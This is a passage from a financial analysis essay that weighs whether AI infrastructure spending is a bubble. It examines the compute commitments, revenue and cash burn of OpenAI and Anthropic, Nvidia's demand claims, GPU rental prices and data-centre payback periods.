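The labs dominate purchases too. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) counted signed contracts for AI computing in November. OpenAI had $730.4 billion in contracts, Anthropic had $671.5 billion, and the next largest buyer, Microsoft, had $70.9 billion. These are face values, and some are upper limits that the labs may never reach.

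Cloud companies count such contracts in their backlog, the work that customers have ordered but not yet received or paid for. Cloud Wars put the combined backlog of Microsoft, Oracle, Google and Amazon at $2.3 trillion in mid-2026. An earlier report by The Information, summarized in Telecom Live's *Two of the biggest cash-burning AI companies, Anthropic and OpenAI*, attributed about half of a $2 trillion total to the two labs. AIStockWire's figures suggest a similar share at Oracle and Amazon. OpenAI's $300 billion contract equals 47% of Oracle's backlog, and the two labs' $248 billion of contracts with Amazon equal half of Amazon's.

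Recent growth was even more lopsided. Amazon's backlog rose 49% to $364 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and one new OpenAI commitment made up more than 80% of the increase, according to The Information, as quoted in Michael Parekh's newsletter. In an earlier article, Cloud Wars estimated that ordinary businesses in every industry accounted for at least half of a $1.63 trillion backlog, and cited this to rebut talk of a bubble. The same estimate leaves up to half of that backlog with two customers.

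Zitron's claim about revenue is harder to test, but Microsoft has published enough for a rough check. *The Rot-Bomb Bubble* (Zitron, 2026) reports that Microsoft's AI revenue in the year to June 2026 was about $34 billion, of which OpenAI paid $24.1 billion, or 71%. It reports that OpenAI paid $10 billion in the following quarter, a figure dasTECHNO's *Microsoft Quartalszahlen* (2026) also gives. Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, had revenue of $33.2 billion that quarter, $10.8 billion more than a year before.

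OpenAI's payments averaged $6 billion a quarter over the year to June. If it paid $6 billion in the September quarter of 2025, it accounted for $4 billion of Azure's growth, or 37%. Its spending was rising, so it probably paid less than that. At $3 billion, its share of the growth would be 65%. This assumes that Microsoft counts all of the money as Azure revenue. On those figures, Azure's business with everyone else grew by somewhere between 19% and 41%. Zitron is right that OpenAI provides most of Microsoft's AI revenue, and he may be right that it provides most of Azure's growth, but Azure would be growing at a healthy rate without it. (Anthropic is among the other customers.)

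He goes wrong when he adds the obligations together, because his total counts some of the same data centres twice. In December he reached more than $4.6 trillion by combining the labs' commitments with the $3 trillion of leases, contracts and guarantees that the Federal Reserve found outside big technology companies' reported debt, a finding that *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026) also covers. Suppose Anthropic owes Google $10 billion for computing, and Google owes $8 billion to the landlords and chip makers who help provide it. Adding the two gives $18 billion, but if Anthropic fails, Google loses $10 billion of revenue and still owes the $8 billion it had meant to pay out of that revenue.

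### The money from outside

Suppliers have long helped customers to buy. Car makers lend to drivers, and these loans aren't usually called fake demand, because drivers repay them out of wages that don't come from the car maker. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended his company's deals on similar grounds in December 2025. A data centre takes one or two years to build, so a lab has to order computing long before it knows what it will earn. The supplier puts up money early, and the lab pays its share as revenue grows. Amodei saw nothing wrong with that in principle. Gurley had heard this explanation, and told Ferriss that giving a customer money it doesn't have is "precisely why this is a questionable behavior".

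Nvidia answered Burry in a memo to analysts, which Dubach summarizes in *Michael Burry's $379 Newsletter*. Nvidia argued that its investments were a small fraction of its revenue and that AI startups raised most of their capital from outsiders. When companies call their deals immaterial, Gurley asks why they bother making them. One plausible reason is competition. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have all invested in Anthropic, and each would rather have the lab's business than see a rival get it. They can't simply use shareholder votes to secure that business, since Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of non-voting shares held mainly by "strategic business partners".

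This case depends on whether the labs have enough income of their own. On a podcast that Cockatoo transcribed, one guest dismissed the worry about circular funding by citing the labs' combined revenue of roughly $100 billion a year. That is a good answer to Burry, though the two labs are in very different positions.

It is fairly clear that customers have paid for nearly all of Anthropic's computing. According to Sacra, more than 11,900 customers each spent at least $100,000 with it in the year to September 2026. Together they paid $26.1 billion, an average of about $2.2 million each, and some 40 million smaller customers brought the total to about $35 billion. According to the reading of its prospectus in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic had raised $141 billion from investors since its founding and still had $131 billion of it in October. It had therefore used only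 about $10 billion of investors' money, including money from suppliers.

Zitron's point about subsidies also looks weaker now. He told Bateman that in the first nine months of 2025, Anthropic's bill from Amazon alone was slightly larger than Anthropic's revenue. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was 1.72 times its total spending on computing and infrastructure.

Some of those customers are startups that depend on venture capital, such as Benchmark's companies, which spend $3,000 a month per developer. Their spending would shrink if funding dried up. Sacra's figures don't separate such startups from banks or manufacturers, so nobody outside Anthropic can say how large the problem is.

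OpenAI looks more like the company Zitron describes. Its annualized revenue of $50 billion comes to $12.5 billion a quarter, and it paid Microsoft alone $10 billion in the quarter to September. That leaves $2.5 billion for Oracle, Amazon, its other suppliers and its staff, so investors must be covering a large part of its costs. But most of the money OpenAI paid Microsoft didn't come from Microsoft's own investment. In the 15 months to September 2026, OpenAI paid Microsoft $34.1 billion, more than two and a half times what Microsoft had ever invested in it. The rest came from OpenAI's customers and from other investors, some of whom, like Amazon, are also its suppliers.

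So Burry's "ridiculously small" is wrong about present demand. The harsher case is much stronger on the backlogs, which depend on demand that doesn't exist yet. The two labs have signed contracts worth $1.4 trillion, about 14 times their combined annual revenue. If the contracts ran for seven years on average, the labs would owe $200 billion a year, twice their current revenue, before paying employees. Amodei used the same figure to illustrate how a lab could overextend itself, by signing so many deals that it needed $200 billion a year by 2027 or 2028. He was talking about one company, while the two labs would reach that figure only together.

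Only Anthropic has published a filing that shows how much of this it could escape. AIStockWire classes $441.7 billion of Anthropic's contracts as impossible to cancel unless a supplier breaks the terms or, in Microsoft's case, fails to deliver some of the capacity. Anthropic can partly cancel another $218 billion. OpenAI has published no such filing, and most of its contracts have no disclosed cancellation terms. Oracle's shareholders therefore can't tell how firm OpenAI's contracts are, though they make up nearly half of Oracle's backlog.

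## The opposing case: that the spending follows real demand

OpenAI and Anthropic have signed up for far more computing than they can pay for today. Jensen Huang, who co-founded Nvidia and ran it until November 2026, thinks that only a shortage of computers is holding back their sales. In November 2025, he responded to talk of a bubble in Nvidia's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) by saying that he saw "something very different". (Nvidia's fiscal years end in January.) He gave a fuller answer in August 2026, in Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026). He said that AI now does useful work and that companies make a profit on its tokens, the small pieces of text by which they meter a model's output, and could sell more of them if they had more computers.

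The venture capitalists Ben Horowitz and David Sacks made a similar case on the *All-In* podcast in October 2026, 鲍 reports. All these men would gain if people believed them. Huang is a large shareholder in Nvidia. Horowitz's firm, Andreessen Horowitz, has a fund for AI infrastructure, and Sacks, who used to run AI policy at the White House, co-founded a venture firm that backs software startups. Horowitz also passed on the views of Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, whose company rents out computers and owns part of Anthropic.

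Put together, their argument has four steps:

1. Computing power is sold out and will stay scarce for a year or more.
2. Older chips still rent for good prices, so their owners aren't stuck with obsolete machines.
3. The owners sign contracts that last longer than they need to recover what the chips cost.
4. Models keep improving, so more customers find a use for them and each customer uses more computing.

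If all four hold, the companies building data centres will get their money back even if investors lose enthusiasm, and Gurley's prediction that "we trip and run out of money" will be wrong.

### The shortage

Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors in August that customers' forecasts pointed to sales doubling in the next fiscal year, but that Nvidia could get enough parts for growth of only about 70%. In November she raised that figure to 75%, according to Kerravala's *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (2026). Sales so far support her account. Nvidia took in $115.8 billion in the quarter to 25 October, slightly more than double the figure a year before.

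The length of the shortage is less certain. Horowitz recalled a private conversation in which Jassy said he didn't expect normal supply before the end of 2028. Nvidia officially forecasts a bottleneck until at least the end of its fiscal 2028, which falls in January 2028, nearly a year earlier.

Horowitz's partner Martin Casado contrasted the boom with the "dark fibre" of the 1990s, the cable that telecoms companies laid on speculation and left unused. He said practically every AI chip is now sold before it is made, 董 reports in *顶尖风投a16z：顶尖人才涌向AI基建，基础设施设计将“推倒重来”*. One big memory maker said it would need three years of production to fill its existing orders.

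The hyperscalers' October results mostly fit the view that the spending follows real demand. *Bubble or Boom?* (Sterling, 2026) reports that four of them told investors they would spend between $720 billion and $740 billion this year. Microsoft evidently wanted more computing than it could get, since it had forecast capex of more than $50 billion for the September quarter but spent $45.2 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. Azure still grew by 48% over the year.

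But some of the shortage is of electricity. Business Insider reported in October that Amazon expected to receive about $5 billion of Nvidia racks before their final sites were ready, and about $3 billion more each month. Amazon replied that keeping hardware near its sites is routine. Morgan Stanley expects American data centres to be 32 gigawatts short of power through 2028, a gap of 34%. Nvidia counts a rack as sold even if it sits unused in a warehouse. Chips could therefore already be fairly plentiful while working data centres are scarce, and the stored chips would add to supply as soon as the power arrived.

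### What older chips earn

Rental prices are better evidence of demand than orders, since someone renting a chip by the hour has little reason to pay for one that sits idle. Horowitz said that rents were rising and that chips were staying in use for six to eight years, where owners once expected three to five. According to a machine-written brief, DoNews' *英伟达GPU租赁价普涨，B300上涨超60%，中国算力获取承压* (2026), Nvidia said on its November call that customers renewing multi-year contracts for Hopper chips, launched in 2022, were paying twice the original price, and that rents for the newer B300 had risen more than 60% since its launch.

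Independent figures are less dramatic. The H100, the best-known Hopper chip, rented for $2.74 an hour in transactions in mid-October, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The median advertised price was $3.53, or 29% more. Even at the lower price, a chip rented around the clock brings in $24,000 a year, which is a lot for a four-year-old design.

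In late November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described "a sudden overhang of supply". This is the most direct evidence yet against Huang, though other data from the same weeks are mixed. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reported that in the week to 28 November the B300's rental price fell 5.7% to $10.85 an hour, while the slightly older B200's rose 4.7% to $9.52. Prices for the H100 and its successor, the H200, also rose. Weekly moves of 5% are weak evidence because two measures of the same chip's rent can differ by 29%. Several months of falling rents across all the models would be hard for Huang's side to explain.

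Even if rents hold up for now, they may fall when the shortage ends. Kress said that Vera Rubin, the generation Nvidia began shipping in August, produces tokens at a thirty-fifth of the previous generation's cost. Suppose an older chip produces $10 worth of tokens an hour. If a new chip can produce the same tokens for 29 cents, customers will keep paying $10 only while every new chip is busy. Once some are idle, their owners will cut prices, and the older chip's rent will fall too. Nvidia's figure is probably a best case, but even a fivefold improvement would let new chips undercut the old one at any price above $2.

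### The payback calculation

Sacks watches the payback period, the time a company needs to recover what it spent. CoreWeave reports a payback of two and a half years on contracts that typically run for five. Sacks said he can't see how these companies lose as long as payback stays that short, though he would get nervous if it lengthened.

Suppose a company spends $100 million on chips and rents them out for five years at a fixed price. The table shows what it earns each year after paying for power and staff. The last column gives the highest interest rate it could afford if it borrowed the full $100 million and repaid the loan from these earnings.

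| Payback period | Cash per year | Cash over five years | Left after recovering $100 million | Highest affordable interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 years | $40 million | $200 million | $100 million | 28.6% |
| 4 years | $25 million | $125 million | $25 million | 7.9% |
| 6 years | $16.7 million | $83.3 million | –$16.7 million | None |

If payback takes two and a half years, Sacks is right by a wide margin. If it takes four years, the contract still outlasts the payback period, so it passes his test. But the test leaves out interest, and with a four-year payback the company would lose money if it borrowed at 8.5%, the average rate that his co-host Chamath Palihapitiya gave for CoreWeave.

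With a six-year payback, the company depends on finding customers after the contract ends. If the chips last eight years and the rent stays constant, it can afford 6.9% interest. If the rent halves after year five, it can afford only about 2%. Horowitz's point about longer working lives therefore matters most to the companies with the worst contracts, which are also the most exposed to a fall in rents.

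The payback period could easily lengthen. By Kress's figures, Nvidia's revenue from each gigawatt of data centre has risen 60%, from about $25 billion with its last generation of chips to $40 billion with Vera Rubin. If owners' costs rose by as much and rents stayed the same, a payback period of 2.5 years would become four. Owners expect to charge more for faster chips, but whether they can will depend on how many of those chips their rivals have bought.

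Huang made a much bolder claim at the end of the August call, saying he had "heard the other day" that $50 billion data centres were earning back their cost in less than a year. To do that, a data centre would have to bring in more than $50 billion a year after running costs, more than OpenAI's annualized revenue in October. Some small or lucky projects may have earned back their cost that quickly, but that can't be typical.

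The table also assumes that the customer pays for all five years. For many of these contracts, that customer is OpenAI or Anthropic.

### Who is using the computers

Huang attributes the growth in demand to people starting to use agents, programs that plan a task and carry it out over many steps. He estimated that an agent needs 15 to 100 times as much computing as a person using a model directly, and said Nvidia, which has about 40,000 employees, might one day have four million agents. Horowitz thinks demand for tokens could grow by nearly 1,000% a year, or almost elevenfold. The chip analyst Dylan Patel argues in *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028* (Patel, 2026) that the two labs outbid everyone else for computing power because they can make more money from it.

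The premise that models keep improving is sound, but chips may not stay scarce, because they are improving too. Kress said that Vera Rubin handles 30 times as many tokens per megawatt as its predecessor. At that rate, a data centre with the new chips could serve eleven times the tokens using about a third of the power. Huang's side would answer that cheaper tokens attract more use. According to DoNews, Kress told investors in November that the cost of a token had fallen by almost 60% since May and that customers had responded by using more computing. So far, the added demand has been enough to keep the chips in use.

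Nvidia's August accounts also show that hyperscalers provided $49 billion of its quarterly data-centre revenue. Other customers provided $40 billion, up 138% in a year. Estrada (2026) wrote that Nvidia had handed sceptics "their toughest rebuttal yet", and the figures do weaken the claim that a few giants are buying all the chips. But the other customers include neoclouds, and Kress said hyperscalers were renting from them to add to their own supply.

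Two other figures show demand from ordinary companies more clearly. Carmakers, banks, manufacturers and health-care companies bought about $15 billion of Nvidia equipment for their own premises over a year. That is small compared with the $89 billion Nvidia's data-centre business took in during a single quarter, but most businesses rent their computing, so the figure understates adoption. Nearly 20 AI startups now have annualized revenue above $1 billion, up from 13 in late 2025. Together with Anthropic's thousands of large customers, these figures are good evidence that businesses are adopting AI quickly.

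Another of Kress's figures supports Gurley's argument more than her own. She said that venture investors had put more than $400 billion into AI in the first half of 2026 and that startups spend roughly 70% of such money on computing, which would be about $280 billion. Nvidia's data-centre revenue in roughly the same six months was about $164 billion. The startups haven't spent all the money yet, and some of it will go on electricity, buildings and other companies' chips. Still, Kress was citing investors' money as evidence of demand, and Gurley expects that money to dry up.

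Nvidia is also helping its customers pay. In August it committed up to $105 billion in credit support so that OpenAI could lease a data centre in Ohio, according to Jon Peddie Research (2026). Kress expected about a quarter of the next year's business to come from labs that Nvidia supports financially. She said the risk was limited because Nvidia could redirect the chips to other customers. That would work if one lab failed while the rest were growing, but in a general reset the other customers would be cutting back too.

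### From shortage to glut

Horowitz argues that a lack of demand ended the internet boom, and that AI has no such problem. But his own experience suggests that rising demand may not prevent a price collapse. In 1999 he was running Loudcloud, an early cloud company, and bandwidth was so scarce that it cost $15 a megabit and he had to sign three-year contracts. By 2001 the price was 50 cents, and anyone who had borrowed to buy at the old price was ruined. Internet use had grown since 1999, but supply had grown much faster. Horowitz applies this lesson to neoclouds, which his firm avoids because the business frightens him.

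Other suppliers have made the same mistake. Cisco, which makes network equipment, struggled to fill its orders in 2000 and wrote off about $2.2 billion of surplus stock in 2001. In 2022 Nvidia took a charge of about $1.3 billion, mostly for excess stock, soon after a long shortage of its graphics cards.

Some of the demand that Kress reported may come from Burry's bullwhip effect, in which buyers pad their orders for fear of a shortage. Suppose Nvidia's customers bought 100 chips this year and need 170 next year. If they expect Nvidia to fill 85% of their requests, they'll ask for 200. Nvidia will then see demand double while supply grows by only 70%, the gap Kress described, even though every customer will get what it needs. Her two numbers would be the same whether the forecasts were honest or padded.

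A lab can also cause double ordering by accident. OpenAI has contracts with Microsoft, Oracle and Amazon, and each of the three needs chips to fulfil its contract. If OpenAI grows more slowly than planned, all three will have bought too many chips.

Casado said he had seen auctions for thousands of chips go on for days and scalpers asking four times the list price. He meant this as proof of scarcity, but scalpers, a good example of Gurley's "interlopers", buy to resell and sell off their stock when prices fall.

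*Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Nvidia's commitments to suppliers and customers had reached $540 billion by November. Those commitments show that Nvidia believes its own forecast. They would also leave it badly exposed if many of its orders turned out to be padded, and would make the mistake much more expensive than in 2022.

### Whether a slowdown would prolong the boom

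The market strategist Ed Yardeni takes a position between Huang's and Gurley's. Ma (2026), in *An AI slowdown that takes some air out of the exuberance*, reported on 30 October that Yardeni sees financial, physical and political limits on building: investors doubt that the spending will pay off, the grid can't supply enough electricity, and many voters don't want data centres nearby. Yardeni called these constraints "healthy for the durability of the AI boom!" He argues that when money is harder to get, it goes to better projects, and companies are less likely to build too much. He expects the hyperscalers to keep their access to funding, but Ma adds that neoclouds may have to pull back because their borrowing costs have soared.

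Economists at Oxford Economics also think a slower buildout would ease inflation and take some pressure off long-term interest rates by reducing demand for chips and other parts. They don't expect a nationwide pause on data centres, and think state and local governments will have more influence over the pace of construction.

The argument is convincing for electricity and permits. A company that can connect only ten data centres a year can't end up with thirty empty ones, although it could still buy chips for all thirty and have to store the ones it can't use while they age. The argument is weaker for credit, because Gurley's reset would also begin with tighter credit. Yardeni assumes lenders will become choosier gradually. He acknowledged that shares could fall further if any of the constraints got worse, because AI now drives so much of corporate earnings and economic growth.

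A mild slowdown might still hurt Nvidia. Ma cites projections that the five big hyperscalers will invest nearly $800 billion this year and $1 trillion a year from 2027 to 2030, so their spending would grow by about 25% in 2027 and then stay flat. Kress had projected $1.3 trillion for 2027. If hyperscalers make up half of Nvidia's business and raise their purchases by only 25%, the other half would have to grow by 125% for Nvidia to reach its forecast of 75% growth. That half grew faster than this in the year to summer 2026, but much of it consists of neoclouds, which may struggle to keep buying at that pace now that borrowing costs them so much more.

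## Whether OpenAI and Anthropic can cover their costs

Much of the new data-centre capacity will recover its cost only if OpenAI and Anthropic can keep paying for it. Gurley compares the two labs with Uber, which burned about $2 billion a year when he sat on its board. That sum gave him "high anxiety", according to Rogelberg. OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in 2026.

### Uber's burn and the labs'

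The dollar amounts exaggerate the difference because the labs also sell far more than Uber did. Uber's 2019 prospectus reported revenue of $3.8 billion for 2016 and $7.9 billion for 2017. Its operations used $2.9 billion of cash in 2016 and $1.4 billion in 2017, so Gurley's figure is close to the average for the two years.

The table shows these figures beside OpenAI's forecasts, from *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026), and Anthropic's accounts, from *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) and *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026).

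| Company and period | Revenue | Cash burned | Burn per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, 2016 | $3.8 billion | $2.9 billion | 76 cents |
| Uber, 2017 | $7.9 billion | $1.4 billion | 18 cents |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | $1.16 billion | $1.5 billion | $1.29 |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | None ($3.9 billion came in) | – |
| OpenAI, 2026 (forecast) | $35 billion | $45 billion | $1.29 |
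| OpenAI, 2027 (forecast) | $105 billion | $40 billion | 38 cents |

The Uber and Anthropic figures exclude capex, while OpenAI's probably include it, so the comparison probably makes OpenAI look slightly worse than it should. Even so, OpenAI burns only 1.7 times as much per dollar of revenue as Uber did in 2016, though seven times as much as Uber did in 2017. The ratio can change quickly. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic was burning as much per dollar of revenue as OpenAI is now, and a year later its operations were bringing in cash.

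But the dollar amounts still matter, because few investors can supply this much money. Uber's accumulated losses before 2023, its first profitable year, came to a little over $30 billion, about twice the figure Gurley gave Parrish. Even that would cover OpenAI's cash burn for only about eight months.

Uber could also cut its spending more easily than the labs can, because they have signed computing contracts that run for years. Much of Uber's cash went on discounts for riders and bonuses for drivers, which it could reduce at short notice. In 2016 it got out of an expensive price war in China by selling its business there to its rival Didi.

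### Anthropic since March

When Gurley spoke, the best public evidence about Anthropic's finances was a court filing by its finance chief, who said the company had spent more than $10 billion training models that had brought in half as much in total. A draft prospectus that Reuters obtained in September showed an operating loss of around $8 billion in 2025 on revenue of $4.6 billion, according to *Anthropic's IPO Can't Wait Forever* (Dotan, Hillier and Renbarger, 2026).

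The numbers that made "scary" a fair description were already out of date in March. Anthropic had released its Opus 4.6 model in February, and programmers took to it so quickly that the company earned more in the first quarter of 2026 than in all of 2025. The quarterly accounts, in billions of dollars, come from Nolan and from Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026). The adjusted margin excludes stock-based pay and non-cash charitable donations.

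| 2026 | Revenue | Growth on previous quarter | Operating profit or loss | Adjusted operating margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 4.7 | – | –1.7 | –13% |
| Second quarter | 11.6 | 144% | 1.0 | 19% |
| Third quarter | 17.0 | 47% | –0.6 | 15% |

Anthropic gave two main reasons for the third-quarter loss. One was a $2 billion noncash charge for matching employees' donations. Without that charge, the company would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. The other was $5 billion of computing rented at short notice, which it said "currently costs significantly more" than computing under its long contracts.

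The short-term rentals support Huang's claim that computers are scarce, since a company with spare capacity wouldn't pay a premium for more. They also show how quickly scarcity can reduce a lab's profits. Anthropic's total computing bill rose by about 75% in one quarter, from $5.6 billion to roughly $9.9 billion, while revenue rose by less than 50%.

Most of Anthropic's computing bill comes from research and training. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, puts the cost of running its models for customers at $2.4 billion in the first half of the year, or 15% of revenue. For Anthropic, at least, this largely refutes Zitron's claim that labs sell their models for less than they cost to run. Anthropic could in principle become very profitable if it stopped developing new models, but its customers would probably leave within months for a rival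 with a better one.

### The $72 billion charge

Anthropic's net loss for the first half of 2026 was $80.7 billion, nearly five times its revenue. (AsiaOne's *Anthropic logged net loss of over $102b in first half of 2026* (2026) gives the same loss in Singapore dollars.) Of that loss, $72.4 billion was a non-cash accounting charge on convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares.

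Suppose an investor lends a startup $10 million in return for a note that can be exchanged for a million shares, each worth $10. A year later new investors pay $50 a share, so the note is now worth $50 million. The startup records the note at its current value, so its recorded debt rises by $40 million. It reports the increase as a loss, although no cash has left the company. When the investor exchanges the note for shares, the startup removes the debt from its accounts and records no further charges on it.

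The other shareholders bear the cost. They have given up shares worth $50 million for $10 million in cash, so each owns a smaller part of the company than if the company had waited and sold shares at the new price.

The charge therefore grows when investors value the company more highly. If Anthropic's valuation had halved while the notes were outstanding, the company would have reported a large gain in the middle of a reset. In the third quarter, a smaller charge of this kind, from changes in the value of the notes and similar agreements, accounted for $21.9 billion of a $23.3 billion net loss, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

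Cash flow is a better guide to whether a company can pay its bills. Anthropic's operations generated $3.93 billion in cash in the first half, and it spent only $482 million on capex, leaving free cash flow of about $3.45 billion. That spending will grow, because Anthropic used to rent finished data centres but has started to buy the chips for some of them itself. Chips and other computing equipment make up around 80% of a data centre's cost.

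### What Anthropic has promised to spend

The draft prospectus in September put Anthropic's commitments at $518 billion. By 10 November the total was $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Some of the increase came from new deals, but the later total also includes leases that haven't started yet, which the draft may have left out.

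About $214 billion of this total comes from deals that Anthropic can still end or that depend on unmet conditions. But the total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic expects to pay under agreements without fixed amounts.

The payments are spread over almost two decades. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the 12 months from October 2026, and a total of $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. If the remaining $380.9 billion is spread evenly over the next three and a quarter years, it comes to $117 billion a year.

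How much revenue would cover those bills? In the third quarter, Anthropic spent about $4.6 billion in cash on everything except computing, or 27 cents of each dollar of revenue. If that share stays the same, 73 cents of each dollar is left for computing, so the company breaks even when

revenue = computing bill ÷ 0.73

The last column of the table compares the result with Anthropic's third-quarter revenue projected over a year, $67.8 billion.

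| Period | Committed spending per year | Revenue needed per year | Multiple of present revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $97 billion | 1.4 |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $117 billion | $161 billion | 2.4 |
| 2031 to 2045 | $30 billion | $41 billion | 0.6 |

The first target looks easy. Anthropic would reach it if revenue grew as fast in the fourth quarter as it did in the third and then stopped growing. The second is harder but requires much slower growth than the company has managed so far. The third is low only because Anthropic hasn't yet ordered most of the computing it will want in the 2030s.

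Anthropic could also survive for years if it missed these targets. It had about $131 billion in October and, by Dina's account, raised more than $100 billion when it went public in November. If its revenue stopped growing and it cancelled no orders, it would lose about $21 billion in the first year and $68 billion a year after that, so its money would last until autumn 2030. If revenue fell by half and stayed there, the money would run out in mid-2029. These rough estimates ignore interest, tax and any computing Anthropic hasn't yet ordered, but they suggest that Anthropic is unlikely to "run out of money", in Gurley's phrase, for at least the next two years.

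### Customers who can leave

Anthropic has long contracts with its suppliers but not with most of its customers. About 80% of its revenue comes from businesses that pay for what they use, and many can cut back or leave with little or no notice. Kahn reports that, as of June, customers had committed to about $10.8 billion of future purchases. That is just over 1% of what Anthropic has since committed to spend. The company is trying to narrow the gap by offering discounts to customers who sign up for several years.

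Anthropic's existing customers were spending about nine times as much in September as a year earlier. They had no long contracts, so they could cut their spending just as fast. Five customers accounted for about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Nearly half of revenue comes through online marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all of which sell competing AI services.

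Falling prices could hurt Anthropic even if customers stay. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that price cuts and discounts reduced the company's third-quarter revenue by about $600 million. So far the effect is small, about 3.5% of revenue. But if a rival forced Anthropic to cut its prices by 30% and customers used no more than before, it would lose 30% of its revenue while its computing bill stayed the same.

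Amodei said at a conference in December 2025 that Anthropic bases its orders on a low-growth scenario, around the 10th percentile of what it expects, so that it can still pay if demand disappoints. If its forecasts are accurate, there is about a one-in-ten chance that growth will be slower than the plan allows for. That is a large risk for a company that owes its suppliers hundreds of billions of dollars, though it might be sensible for a startup. The forecasts are also uncertain, because nobody has much experience forecasting a business that grew more than twelvefold in a year.

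### OpenAI

OpenAI is in a weaker position than Anthropic. Its adjusted operating loss grew from $10.1 billion in the second quarter to $10.9 billion in the third. Revenue rose by almost half to $10 billion, so the loss fell from 150% of revenue to 109%, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. OpenAI took in $3.3 billion more than in the previous quarter and spent $4.1 billion more, or $1.24 for each extra dollar of revenue. The equivalent figure for Anthropic, which was paying a premium for computing at the time, was about 95 cents.

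OpenAI's revenue for the quarter was only just enough to pay Microsoft, so investors had to cover its other costs.

If OpenAI counted sales through partners the way Anthropic does, it would report higher revenue and burn less cash per dollar of revenue, but its total cash losses would be the same.

In early December the recovery seemed to have stalled. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20% below its target, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*. Several early testers had disliked GPT-6.2, and Google, Anthropic and Amazon were competing for the same customers. OpenAI replied that its annualized sales to businesses had doubled in the third quarter and that its advertising was growing rapidly. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI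 Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, puts advertising revenue at $1 billion a year in August, which is too little to make much difference to total revenue yet.

OpenAI's revenue hardly grew in the first two months of the fourth quarter of 2026, but that doesn't prove much. The company had cancelled the release of its previous model because of safety concerns, so for part of that time it had less to sell than planned. Still, its forecast leaves little room for delays. To bring in $105 billion in 2027, starting from an annual rate of $50 billion, OpenAI would have to increase its revenue by about 11% every month, or about 37% a quarter, and reach an annual rate of about $175 billion by December. It grew faster than that in the third quarter of 2026, but by only 18% in the second.

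### HSBC's funding gap

In February 2026, analysts at the bank HSBC estimated that OpenAI would need another $207 billion by 2030 to pay for the computing it rents from Microsoft and Amazon. Rogelberg also cites an estimate that OpenAI would burn $280 billion in total by then. In a plan it presented in July, OpenAI projected negative free cash flow of $278 billion from 2026 to 2030.

The gap has shrunk since February because OpenAI has raised a lot of money. If OpenAI burns $45 billion this year, it will have $233 billion of its planned $278 billion burn left for 2027 to 2030. It has $130 billion on its balance sheet, a person familiar with its finances told Forlini, so it needs about $103 billion more. The July plan may have assumed the $25 billion burn that OpenAI originally forecast for 2026, in which case OpenAI needs about $123 billion more. Either way, the gap is now a little over half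 of HSBC's figure, if the rest of OpenAI's plan works out.

On that plan, OpenAI's cash would last until about spring 2029. If it took in $50 billion in 2027 instead of $105 billion and couldn't cut its costs, it would burn $95 billion that year and run out of money around May 2028. This is close to a worst case, because some costs would fall if customers used its models less. But OpenAI has $730 billion of computing contracts, so it may have less room to cut costs than its investors hope.

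OpenAI's trouble raising money is therefore more worrying than its bank balance. In September it was in early talks to raise at least $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion. By December it was seeking $20 billion at $1.25 trillion and had given investors more time to decide. No major agency has given it a credit rating, which makes borrowing expensive.

An investor who buys shares at a $1.25 trillion valuation and wants a return of 12% a year needs OpenAI to be worth about $2 trillion at the end of 2030, even if it issues no more shares. At 25 times earnings, OpenAI would need profits of about $79 billion a year, after several years in which it plans to burn $278 billion. *Wall Street still can’t price AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports a similar point from Nizar Tarhuni of the data firm PitchBook, who said at a conference that it's hard to persuade investors to buy a company when 80% of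 its value depends on profits more than a decade away. He thinks Anthropic is easier to sell because investors can base their price on the cash it will bring in over the next two or three years.

OpenAI is seeking a valuation only slightly below Anthropic's, which was about $1.4 trillion in early December, according to the Financial Times. An investor in both companies told the newspaper that they "do not deserve to be within 20 per cent of one another". OpenAI plans to go public in 2027, and two investors said it might have to accept a valuation below $1.25 trillion. A lower valuation is one of the two things Gurley means by a reset, and it could happen without OpenAI running short of cash.

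### Smaller labs and startups

Gurley's claim that 30 or 40 AI startups are losing billions of dollars a year is harder to check, since private companies rarely publish accounts. Venture investors put more than $400 billion into AI in the first half of 2026, according to Kress, which is enough to fund losses on that scale. But a company can lose billions year after year only if investors value it at tens of billions, and many well-known AI startups are valued at much less. Gurley's count is probably too high if he meant that each startup loses at least $2 billion a year. A count of 30 or 40 is more plausible for startups losing hundreds of millions.

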